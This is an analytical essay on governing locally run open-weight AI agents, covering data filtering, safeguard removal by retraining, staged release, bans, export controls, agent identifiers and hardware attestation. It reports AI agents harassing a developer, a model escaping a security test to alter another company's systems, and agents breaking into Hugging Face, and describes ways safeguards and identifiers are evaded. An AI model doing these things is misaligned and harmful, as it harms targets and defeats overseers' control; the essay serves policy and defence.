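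- Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. DeepSeek publishes weights but also serves its models to customers, so the name of the model does not reveal who was running it.
- TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reported in August on a hacking tool that combined eight AI models and was "fully open source". As with OpenClaw, that label does not reveal where the models ran.
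- Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November by a security company, traced a network of 12 agents to a single operator who had targeted organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. This is a striking example of how much one person can run, but the number of agents is no guide to where their models were.

It is hard to find a well-documented case in which investigators confirmed that a harmful agent was running on local open weights, traced its operator and stopped it. This may be because such agents are still uncommon. Attackers can use stronger models through a provider without having to buy hardware.

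But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that fully local agents are rare, and no evidence that they are easy to stop. A victim can see what an agent does to its systems, but usually not which model the agent used or where that model ran. Hugging Face could not tell even with its own logs and specialists. The Rathbun and Hugging Face cases are unusually well documented because the people running the agents eventually came forward, which a criminal with a local agent has little reason to do.

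## What can be done before the weights are published?

A developer has far more control over an open-weight model before publication than afterwards. The developer decides what the model learns, how hard its safeguards are to remove, which tests to run and who can use the model first. Governments can also act at this stage by reviewing a model or forbidding its release. If the model ends up in a fully local agent, the developer cannot intervene later.

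### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The harmful knowledge is still in the model, so anyone who retrains it to stop refusing can get that knowledge out. A developer can avoid this by removing texts on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns about it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A program first searched each document for words from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. If it found two or more of them, a small classifier judged whether the document was really about the unwanted topics. The word search cleared almost 92% of documents, so the classifier checked only the rest and used less than 1% of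 the computing power that training required.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It trained one on all the data. For the most strictly filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, 8.42% of those in the main training phase.

The researchers also had to fix the standard test, because a model could get 46% of its four-option questions right by always picking the longest answer. On a harder version, in which a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in the filtered models' performance on unrelated subjects.

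Next, they tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. They also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an honest operator might when adapting a model to a new job. This quickly undid one of the best post-training safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

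O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of retraining. They think an attacker might have more trouble finding good training material, since the harmless test materials alone cost over $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, are unsure whether this would be much of an obstacle.

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology-related datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had been trained on the full biology data. After they retrained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general abilities would predict.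 They concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

The two results are hard to compare. OpenAI halved some of its biology data, while O'Brien and colleagues removed every document they flagged, and a model may learn a fact just as well from half as many texts. O'Brien and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different products. But gpt-oss is much more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a capable model might infer some of the information that was filtered out. Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, raises this possibility in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* and treats filtering as an open research question. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and complain that developers rarely publish them.

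More recent work suggests that a finer filter could do better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. For example, such a filter might remove a sentence on food poisoning from an article about a greenhouse and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

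The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on medical exam questions but lost only a little of its knowledge of biology. When whole documents were removed instead, the result matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

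That trend is promising, but in the same study, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training effort to restore the missing knowledge as models grew. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also about 1,500 times the size of the largest model Rathi and Radford trained. OpenAI's result is the weakest of the three filtering results and the only one from a model that many people use.

### Dangerous knowledge and ordinary abilities

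Even perfect filtering of the training data would not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well. Many agents have a search tool and can fetch such passages themselves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers online and the same may be true of models. They knew of no test of this in large models.

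A more basic limitation of filtering is that most of the harm an agent can do requires no rare knowledge. The agent MJ Rathbun searched the web, wrote a blog post and published it. An agent that defrauds people needs to write a convincing letter, send it and answer the reply. A developer cannot remove these abilities without ruining the model for everyone else, because they are what people want an agent for.

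The experiments fit this reasoning, although none tested agents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their success with earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in a small part of the data, such as a laboratory method, but fails on general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive, which don't depend on any particular document.

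Hacking falls somewhere in between because it involves specialist knowledge, but programmers use much of the same knowledge to find and fix flaws. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. For now, filtering looks most useful for limiting the worst harm an agent could do in a few fields such as biology. It also doesn't require anyone to monitor the agent, which is an advantage when monitoring isn't possible.

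### Making safeguards harder to remove

A developer who cannot remove an ability might still try to make the model refuse to misuse it, and to make that refusal last. Researchers have tried several approaches. "Unlearning" trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Other methods simulate an attacker's retraining during training, so that the model learns to withstand it.

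The inventors of these methods often report that they survive retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack them, the best last for only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

It is also hard to tell which methods are best because, as *TamperBench* (2026) points out, researchers use different attacks and different measures of success. The paper offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes more ambitious attempts to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could then leave out of the release. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

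Lasting refusals would help with some of the ordinary misuse that filtering cannot address. A model that always refused to write fraudulent letters, for example, would be less useful to a fraudster. But a model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, and a fraudster could divide the work into steps that each look innocent. The agent Rathbun published its attack even though its operator used no elaborate tricks to get around safeguards.

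### Testing what an attacker could make

Because people can remove a model's safeguards, a test of the published version may reveal little about what an attacker could do with it. Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used the company's own training methods to make the model stop refusing requests and become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

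The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly every biology test. On most of these tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk in either field.

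Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Thinking Machines has since reported one for its Inkling models. It retrained them to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It also gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage, which are more relevant to agents than results on a biology exam.

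Both companies relied partly on a comparison with models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is freely available. But if every developer reasons this way, each can add a little risk and use the last release as the baseline. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review the total added risk.

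Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may be right that an open-weight model is no more likely than a closed one to ignore its instructions. But if a closed model does so, its provider can cut it off, while the developer of an open-weight model depends on the operator to notice.

### Releasing a model in stages

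A developer can widen access gradually to delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with a small group using the model through the company's servers. Vetted defenders can then adapt the model to their own needs, and vetted researchers can examine its inner workings. The public gets monitored access next, and the company would release the weights last, if at all. It would move to a new stage only when the evidence supported it.

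Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, followed a similar path with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave more people access through its servers, and it published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI. Their framework would allow full release when the risks are broadly acceptable even after someone modifies the model. It calls for staged or restricted release when the risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, and for no release when they are unacceptable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed.

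Delaying publication helps defenders most when they can use the time to fix something. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, so that they could prepare their defences. Defenders have less to fix when the threat is an agent that sends persuasive fraudulent letters, but monitored access before publication would still show the developer how people misuse the model.

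Developers have not settled how to decide when a stage should end. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it does not yet know what evidence would justify moving to the next one. Developers also face commercial pressure to hurry, and a cautious developer gains little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

Some developers may stop short of publishing weights. Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets customers retrain a model that stays on the provider's computers. The company says this provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. It has a commercial interest in that view, and an operator who wants privacy or independence from providers would disagree.

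### Reviews and bans

These measures are voluntary unless a government requires them. In August 2026 the US government had a new voluntary programme to review the safety of AI models, but it apparently excluded open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) called for the programme to include them and for Congress to make reviews mandatory.

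MacCarthy used Meta's Muse Spark as an example. Meta had disclosed that version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason to test the new version less rigorously just because anyone would be able to download it.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested versions of their open-weight models without the safeguards, and a government reviewer could require the same. Such tests address the common objection that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because a bad actor will use a version without the safeguards. MacCarthy replies to this objection that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. His reply is weaker, because the provider of a closed model may catch them doing it and close their accounts.

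MacCarthy argues that a review also needs consequences, so the government should ban models that fail it. Critics reply that such a ban would be impossible to enforce. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." On this view, law-abiding companies and researchers would lose the model while criminals kept it.

MacCarthy responds that most people get weights from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Some copies would survive, but ordinary users and businesses would find them as unattractive as other goods on the dark web. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people violate those bans.

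How well a ban would work depends on its timing and the size of the model. If a government blocks a model before publication, the only copies to track down would be stolen ones. After publication, a ban would work best on the largest models. Few people can run Kimi K3 without renting hardware, so cloud companies could block most users. But people can run a smaller model on a gaming computer and share it on a portable drive. MacCarthy is therefore too confident in writing that bad actors "would have to" go through a repository or a cloud company.

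Repositories would also have trouble recognising a banned model, because a user could retrain it slightly, rename it and upload it again. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of others. Casper and colleagues note that such sites already struggle to find and remove models that break the sites' rules.

The United States can forbid Meta from releasing a model, but it cannot forbid Moonshot or Z.AI from releasing one in China, where users have their own repositories, such as ModelScope. MacCarthy considers this the real enforcement problem. He proposes that the United States cooperate with China on narrow technical risks and require a safety review for any model sold in the American market. The review requirement would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to comply, but it would have less influence on a developer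 that gives its weights away and expects nothing in return.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology abroad. In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

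Such an order could not recall published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints".

To comply with an export control before publication, a developer would have to check who was downloading its model. Just Security objected in 2025 that this would destroy the open access that makes such models useful and would do little about domestic misuse. The developer would also have to stop approved users from sharing the files, which is difficult once they have downloaded them.

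The US government considered measures against Chinese models in the summer of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. More than 230 companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models.

### What restrictions would cost

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by companies including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, argues that open weights lower costs, encourage competition and let customers keep control of their data. Many of the signatories make money from open models, or from the chips and services used to run them. The letter nevertheless concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

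Privacy is a particularly strong reason to run an agent locally. A doctor or lawyer can use a local agent without giving another company their clients' letters. A local model can also work where the internet connection is poor.

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside. Thinking Machines credits this access with showing how shallow refusal training is. That finding is a large part of the reason for trying to filter data. Restrictions on weights could therefore slow the search for better safeguards.

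Open weights also give countries some independence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered specialised AI chips. Countries without such chips can't train an advanced model, but they can download a small one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. If they had to rely on hosted models, they would send their data abroad and depend on a foreign company's terms.

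Open weights were also useful to Hugging Face when it investigated the July 2026 break-in. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The attacker then stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face needed to sort through a record of more than 17,000 events, and when the filters on hosted models blocked this work, it used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead.

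The company reported that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because it ran the model itself, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before they need one.

The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview with Fortune (2026): "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business depends on open models, but the incident supports his point. Restrictions on open weights would not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI was running the attacking models itself. A ban on Chinese models could have slowed the response. Providers could partly solve the problem by relaxing their filters for vetted defenders, although those defenders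 would still have to send sensitive data to the providers.

### Would restrictions push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could make their use harder to oversee, and calls this the "open-weight paradox". If people lose legal access and have no supervised alternative, some will use informal channels and others will turn to providers in countries with looser rules.

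The evidence that restricting open weights would push their use out of sight comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips past American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, and weights are easier to smuggle than chips. But the examples don't measure how many people gave up instead, and a restriction could push some use out of sight and still reduce total harm.

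It is also unclear how much visibility regulators would lose under a ban. Developers already cannot see agents that run entirely locally, whether or not the models are legal. Regulators would lose more if a ban drove people away from hosting services, which can see the prompts, or from public repositories, where researchers can examine modified models.

Gomes accepts that governments could avoid some of this displacement by pairing restrictions with alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. People who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. Gomes would rather leave weights widely available and build checks into the hardware that runs them.

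The paradox applies mainly to models that people already have or can get from another country. If a developer withholds a new model that nobody else can match, people have no copies to use in secret. That advantage lasts only until another developer publishes an equivalent model.

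## Can an identifier work when no company issues it?

An agent identifier shows others which agent they are dealing with, and sometimes whose agent it is. A provider can attach one to every agent it runs, but the operator of a fully local agent has to create one or get one from someone else. Website owners then have to decide how much to trust it.

### What an identifier contains

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe an identifier that combines a unique string of characters, like an aircraft's tail number, with a set of attributes, meaning information about the agent or links to that information. They tentatively suggest including a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or were created by it. An identifier could also carry safety certificates or, where the stakes are high, information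 about the user.

The identifier refers to one instance of a system, roughly a single chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if one has harmful instructions or an attacker has hijacked it. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that malfunctions and spams discussion forums. Each forum could block the agent and report its identifier to the provider, which would notice several complaints about the same agent and could shut it down. If the agent is fully local, no provider receives the complaints, so the identifier would have to lead to the operator.

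An identifier has to withstand three threats:

- Someone alters it on its way to the recipient.
- An attacker forges an identifier and claims that a trusted issuer created it.
- An attacker takes a genuine identifier and attaches it to the wrong agent.

Ordinary web encryption prevents anyone from altering an identifier in transit, and an issuer can make its identifiers hard to forge by signing them digitally. To stop the wrong agent from using a genuine identifier, the issuer has to bind it to each message the right agent sends. A provider can do this because the agent's output comes from the provider's computers. A fully local agent's output comes from the operator's computer, so the operator does the binding and can attach the identifier to any program.

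### A free, automatic issuer

Chan and colleagues designed their scheme for providers and left agents that people run themselves to future work. They worried that if services began to require identifiers, people who run their own agents would lose access or have to use a provider. They suggested a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites certificates for encrypted connections. The software that runs an agent would request an identifier and attach it, with little effort from the operator.

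Let's Encrypt is only a partial model for agent identifiers. It can issue certificates automatically because it checks only that the applicant controls a particular web domain. It can test this over the internet, for example by asking the applicant to put a certain file on the site. An issuer of agent identifiers has no equivalent fact to check. It could confirm that an applicant holds a cryptographic key, but not that the key belongs to a particular kind of agent, or to an agent at all. A Let's Encrypt certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest, since a fraudulent shop can get one as easily as an honest shop.

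### One signed request, step by step

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to identify themselves to websites. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google. They expect companies to sign their bots' requests, but an individual can use the same method.

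Suppose an operator has a fully local agent that checks prices at an online bookshop. The operator uses a certifier, an organisation that publishes agents' keys. (Web Bot Auth doesn't require a certifier, and an operator with a website could publish the key there.)

1. The operator's software creates a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The agent signs messages with the private key, which the operator keeps secret. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.
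2. The operator sends the public key to the certifier, which publishes it in a small file at a fixed web address. That address is now the agent's identifier. The operator can later replace the key without changing the address.
3. The agent prepares a request for the price of a book and adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. One header contains the address of the key file. Another lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key to use. The last contains the signature.
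4. The bookshop fetches the key file from that address and finds the right key. It can keep a copy so that it doesn't have to fetch the file again for every request.
5. The bookshop checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone used a different private key or changed anything that the signature covers.

If the check succeeds, the bookshop knows that someone with the private key made the signature, and it can recognise the same key holder later. Scott Shambaugh wanted similar proof of control when he asked MJ Rathbun's operator to post a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

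The check leaves a great deal unproven:

- The bookshop doesn't learn which model wrote the request. The operator can switch from Qwen to Claude and keep the same key, or write the request by hand.
- It doesn't learn the agent's instructions. Editing its SOUL.md file has no effect on the key.
- It has no assurance that the agent will behave well. A fraudster's agent can sign its requests correctly.
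- It doesn't learn who owns the agent, unless the certifier has checked the operator's identity and is willing to share it.

Meunier and Major acknowledge most of these limits. Their system is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

The signature may not cover what the agent asked for. At a minimum, it covers the bookshop's domain, the address of the key file, and details such as the expiry time. Anyone who obtained the signed headers could reuse them for a different request to the same shop until they expired. Meunier and Major recommend that they expire within 24 hours. An agent can prevent much of this reuse by also signing the page address and the contents of the request. In an email to an IETF mailing list, Cloudflare's Patton (2025) was concerned that this kind of signature might not be secure enough, and proposed tying it to the encrypted connection that carries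 it.

A certifier could publish a description of the agent along with its key. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a card that lists an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. But the agent's side supplies this information, so its reliability depends on the person who filled in the card.

A certifier's approval also means little if the certifier doesn't check what it is told. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. An outside study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Even if a certifier inspected a home agent diligently, the operator could change the agent as soon as the inspection was over.

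### Tying an agent to a person

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove that a particular person authorised an agent. The method builds on OpenID Connect, the technology behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three digital credentials called tokens.

The operator first logs in to an identity service such as Google's, which issues a token with information about the operator. The operator then registers the agent with the service, and a second token describes the agent. Finally, the operator signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act. A bookshop that trusts the identity service can check all three.

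The delegation token can include an expiry date and limits on what the agent may do. If the bookshop enforces a spending limit, for example, the limit will hold even if a hostile email tricks the agent into trying to order a thousand books. Such a limit is more reliable than an instruction in the agent's prompt, but the operator depends on the shop to enforce it.

South and colleagues consider their system feasible for self-hosted agents, but mainly describe organisations that already manage their employees' accounts. For an individual, the strength of the link to a real person depends on how carefully the identity service checks its users. An ordinary email account, which people can open under a false name, may be enough to get a token. The description of a local agent is even weaker evidence, because the operator supplies it.

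Delegation also gets harder when one agent passes work to another. The bookshop would need to know that each agent in the chain had permission to involve the next, and that none gained powers the operator never granted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no deployed standard for checking such a chain. They also cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

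A website may not need to know the operator's name if someone else can find it when necessary. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe such a scheme, which came out of a workshop held that August. An independent registry would link each registered agent to a legally responsible person or company and issue the agent a pseudonym. They compare the pseudonym to a licence plate, which can be traced to a driver through the registry but not by strangers. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process, after the agent had caused harm.

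Such a registry might have helped Shambaugh find out who was running the agent that attacked him. A signature alone would have added little, since he already knew that the posts came from one GitHub account. But the agent's operator wanted to stay anonymous and would have had little reason to register unless a site such as GitHub required it.

### Proving what software is running

Even a verified owner can misdescribe an agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a signed log of an agent's actions cannot show that the claimed model produced the output on unmodified hardware. The agent's own software writes the log, and on a home computer the operator controls that software.

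Hardware attestation is meant to get this evidence from the computer's chips instead. It often uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area where software can run without interference from the rest of the machine. When a program loads there, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware then signs a statement containing the fingerprint. Anyone with the program's public code can calculate the expected fingerprint and compare the two.

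In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They wanted to prove to users that a particular safety filter had checked the agent's answers. They put the filter inside a protected environment, along with a program that controlled everything entering and leaving the agent. For each answer, the hardware signed a statement containing the fingerprint of this software and a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply.

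The system detected every simulated attempt to cheat, including 10 in which the researchers changed the filter's code and 100 in which they changed the agent's answer. It increased response times by 34% on average. It needed a computer that cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for one that could run OpenClaw without the protection.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. One filter they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a malicious operator could study its public code to find ways around it. The statement also didn't cover the agent's private instructions or identify the model's weights. The agent was a hybrid that used GPT-5.1 through an outside service.

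Attestation could in principle cover the weights too, if the model ran inside the protected environment. A website could then confirm that it was dealing with, say, an unmodified copy of Qwen. But *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. Even complete knowledge of the software would not be enough to predict how the agent will act, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

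This approach works poorly on home computers. Jin and colleagues note that phones use protected environments to store fingerprints and keys, and that cloud companies offer larger ones. A gaming computer usually has no protected environment that could cover both a large model and the graphics card it runs on. The operator could rent a suitable machine, but the agent would then depend on a compute provider. For example, Jin and colleagues' proof requires users to trust Amazon.

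Many home computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can record fingerprints of software as it loads and sign them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes using a TPM to link an agent's output to the fingerprint of its model. However, its experiment used a software imitation of the chip, so it does not show that the method works on real home computers. A TPM also relies on other software to take the fingerprints, so a website would have to trust every program involved, from start-up to the agent itself. The computer's owner can change any of those programs and has physical access to the hardware.

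*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes two methods that need no special hardware. A checker can rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs and see whether the outputs match. This suits open-weight models because the checker can download the weights, but the operator would have to hand over the agent's prompts, which might include private letters. Alternatively, the operator can produce a mathematical proof that the model performed the computation, and others can check the proof without repeating the computation. Jin and colleagues call the cost of such proofs "prohibitive".

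### Lent, stolen and discarded identifiers

An operator can copy a private key as easily as any other file, so they can lend or sell an identifier. Chan and colleagues compare this with adults buying alcohol for minors, which is also hard to prevent. They think owners may hesitate to lend an identifier because the borrower could damage its reputation. This will deter only owners whose identifiers have a good reputation.

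Copying also makes it unclear which agent an identifier refers to. Someone who duplicates an OpenClaw installation gets two agents that start with the same memories and credentials but may then develop differently. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to keep track of agents that split, multiply or merge. A provider could record these events on its own computers, but a registry would depend on local operators to report them.

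Malware has already stolen an OpenClaw agent's files from a user's computer, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in February 2026. Hudson Rock, the cybersecurity company that discovered the theft, found that the malware collected many kinds of sensitive files and was not designed to target OpenClaw. The stolen files included the private key that the victim's device used to sign messages within OpenClaw. The company warned that a thief could use this key to pose as the device. A Web Bot Auth key in the same folder would have been just as exposed.

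The victim of such a theft can delete the public key from the published file, but Web Bot Auth has no way to alert websites. Sites that have saved a copy will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh it, which could take a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's example. Until then, anything the thief does will appear under the victim's identifier. Chan and colleagues warn that this could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

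A home computer's hardware could help more with this problem than with attestation. A TPM can store a private key and sign messages without releasing it. Malware therefore cannot copy the key, although it could still request signatures while it remained on the computer. Storing the key this way would also make lending less convenient.

An operator could still discard an identifier that has a bad reputation and create another. Meunier and Major say their protocol does not try to prevent this. A free, automatic issuer would make it easier, because the operator could replace the identifier at no cost. To discourage this, an issuer could charge a fee, or check applicants' identities and reject those it had banned. Honest operators would then also have to pay or give up some of their anonymity.

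### The privacy cost

Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could use it to track that person. They recommend keys that represent a company or a role, such as a news aggregator. This advice is difficult to follow for an agent that works for only one person, because its key can be used to track that person even if no name is attached. Websites that shared their records could follow the agent from a bookshop to a clinic to a political forum.

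An operator can reduce this risk by using a different identifier for each website. Hadfield and colleagues call their pseudonyms "pairwise", which normally means this. But with separate identifiers, sites can't easily warn each other about an agent, and the shared incident history that Chan and colleagues proposed becomes much harder to keep. The registry could connect the records, but it would then hold the information that the separate identifiers were meant to conceal.

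South and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own system, whose identity service could track which sites an agent uses. They discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the operator keeps and the agent presents directly to a website. The agent can limit what it reveals to the facts a site needs, such as that a real person is responsible for it, and the site doesn't have to contact a central service. This protects privacy better, but the software is less mature.

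Hackers could also steal any list of agents and their owners, or a government could force the organisation that keeps it to reveal names. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that even the threat of losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. It concludes that linking agents to people won't be appropriate for every use. Many operators run agents locally to keep their affairs private. A registry would not see their prompts, but if websites looked up an agent each time it visited, the registry could learn which sites it had visited.

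## Can websites and services do the checking instead?

An operator can run a fully local agent without any company's permission. But the agent still needs a ticket seller to buy a train ticket, a bank to move money and GitHub to submit code to a project hosted there. Each of these services can refuse to deal with the agent, whichever model it uses and wherever that model runs.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggested that services use this power to set conditions for access. A bank, for example, could turn away any agent without an identifier from a source the bank trusts. This would give operators a reason to adopt safeguards that nobody can force onto their computers. In this approach, called platform-side verification, the website or service does the checking instead of the company behind the model. The service can also keep its own record of what the agent does there,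 which helps when the only other log is on the operator's machine.

Checks by websites and services work only when an agent needs something from a service that runs them. An agent that sorts files on a home computer may never contact one. Conditions on access also have no effect on an agent that breaks in, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A follow-up investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out that attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Hugging Face needed better security to stop them.

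### From acceptance to refusal

A service can choose how strictly to treat an agent. Chan and colleagues discuss most of the options below, but do not arrange them on a single scale.

| Response | What the service has to find out | Effect on a fully local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Nothing | Same access as anyone else |
| Limit its rate | Which requests come from the same visitor or account | Slower work |
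| Demand an identifier | Whether the identifier is genuine and who stands behind it | No access until the operator gets one the service trusts |
| Demand proof of a human | Whether a person is present or has approved the action | A pause until the operator steps in |
| Refuse it | Whether the visitor is an agent | No access |

A service can combine these measures. An online bookshop might let any agent look up prices, limit how often it does so, ask for an identifier before taking an order, and ask the owner to approve anything expensive. Chan and colleagues suggest making checks stricter where the risk is higher. They would start with services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and focus more on businesses' agents than on personal ones.

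Rate limits are the least demanding option for services and users, because the service doesn't have to know whether a visitor is an agent. If a forum lets each new account post five times a day, the rule slows down a spamming agent and a spamming person equally. But one operator can get around the limit by opening many accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how well the service checks new accounts.

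Chan and colleagues suggest that services require proof of a human identity for risky actions, much as banks check who their customers are. They worry that agents could forge identity documents or steal real ones. They also ask whether people could prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

A service can demand an identifier from every visitor, but most websites would lose customers by doing so. They want to ask only agents, so they must be able to recognise agents that haven't announced themselves.

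### Cloudflare's rules

Many websites leave this checking to Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for them. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker put its share at more than 20% of web domains, so its default settings affect agents across much of the web.

In July 2026 Cloudflare began letting all its customers, including those on its free plan, set separate rules for three kinds of AI traffic. "Search" bots index a site, "training" bots collect text for training models, and "agent" bots act for a person, usually in real time. Agent bots include assistants that fetch a page to answer a question and agents that operate a web browser.

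Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. It used to let verified bots in automatically, but now a verified bot gets in only if the website's rule for that kind of bot allows it.

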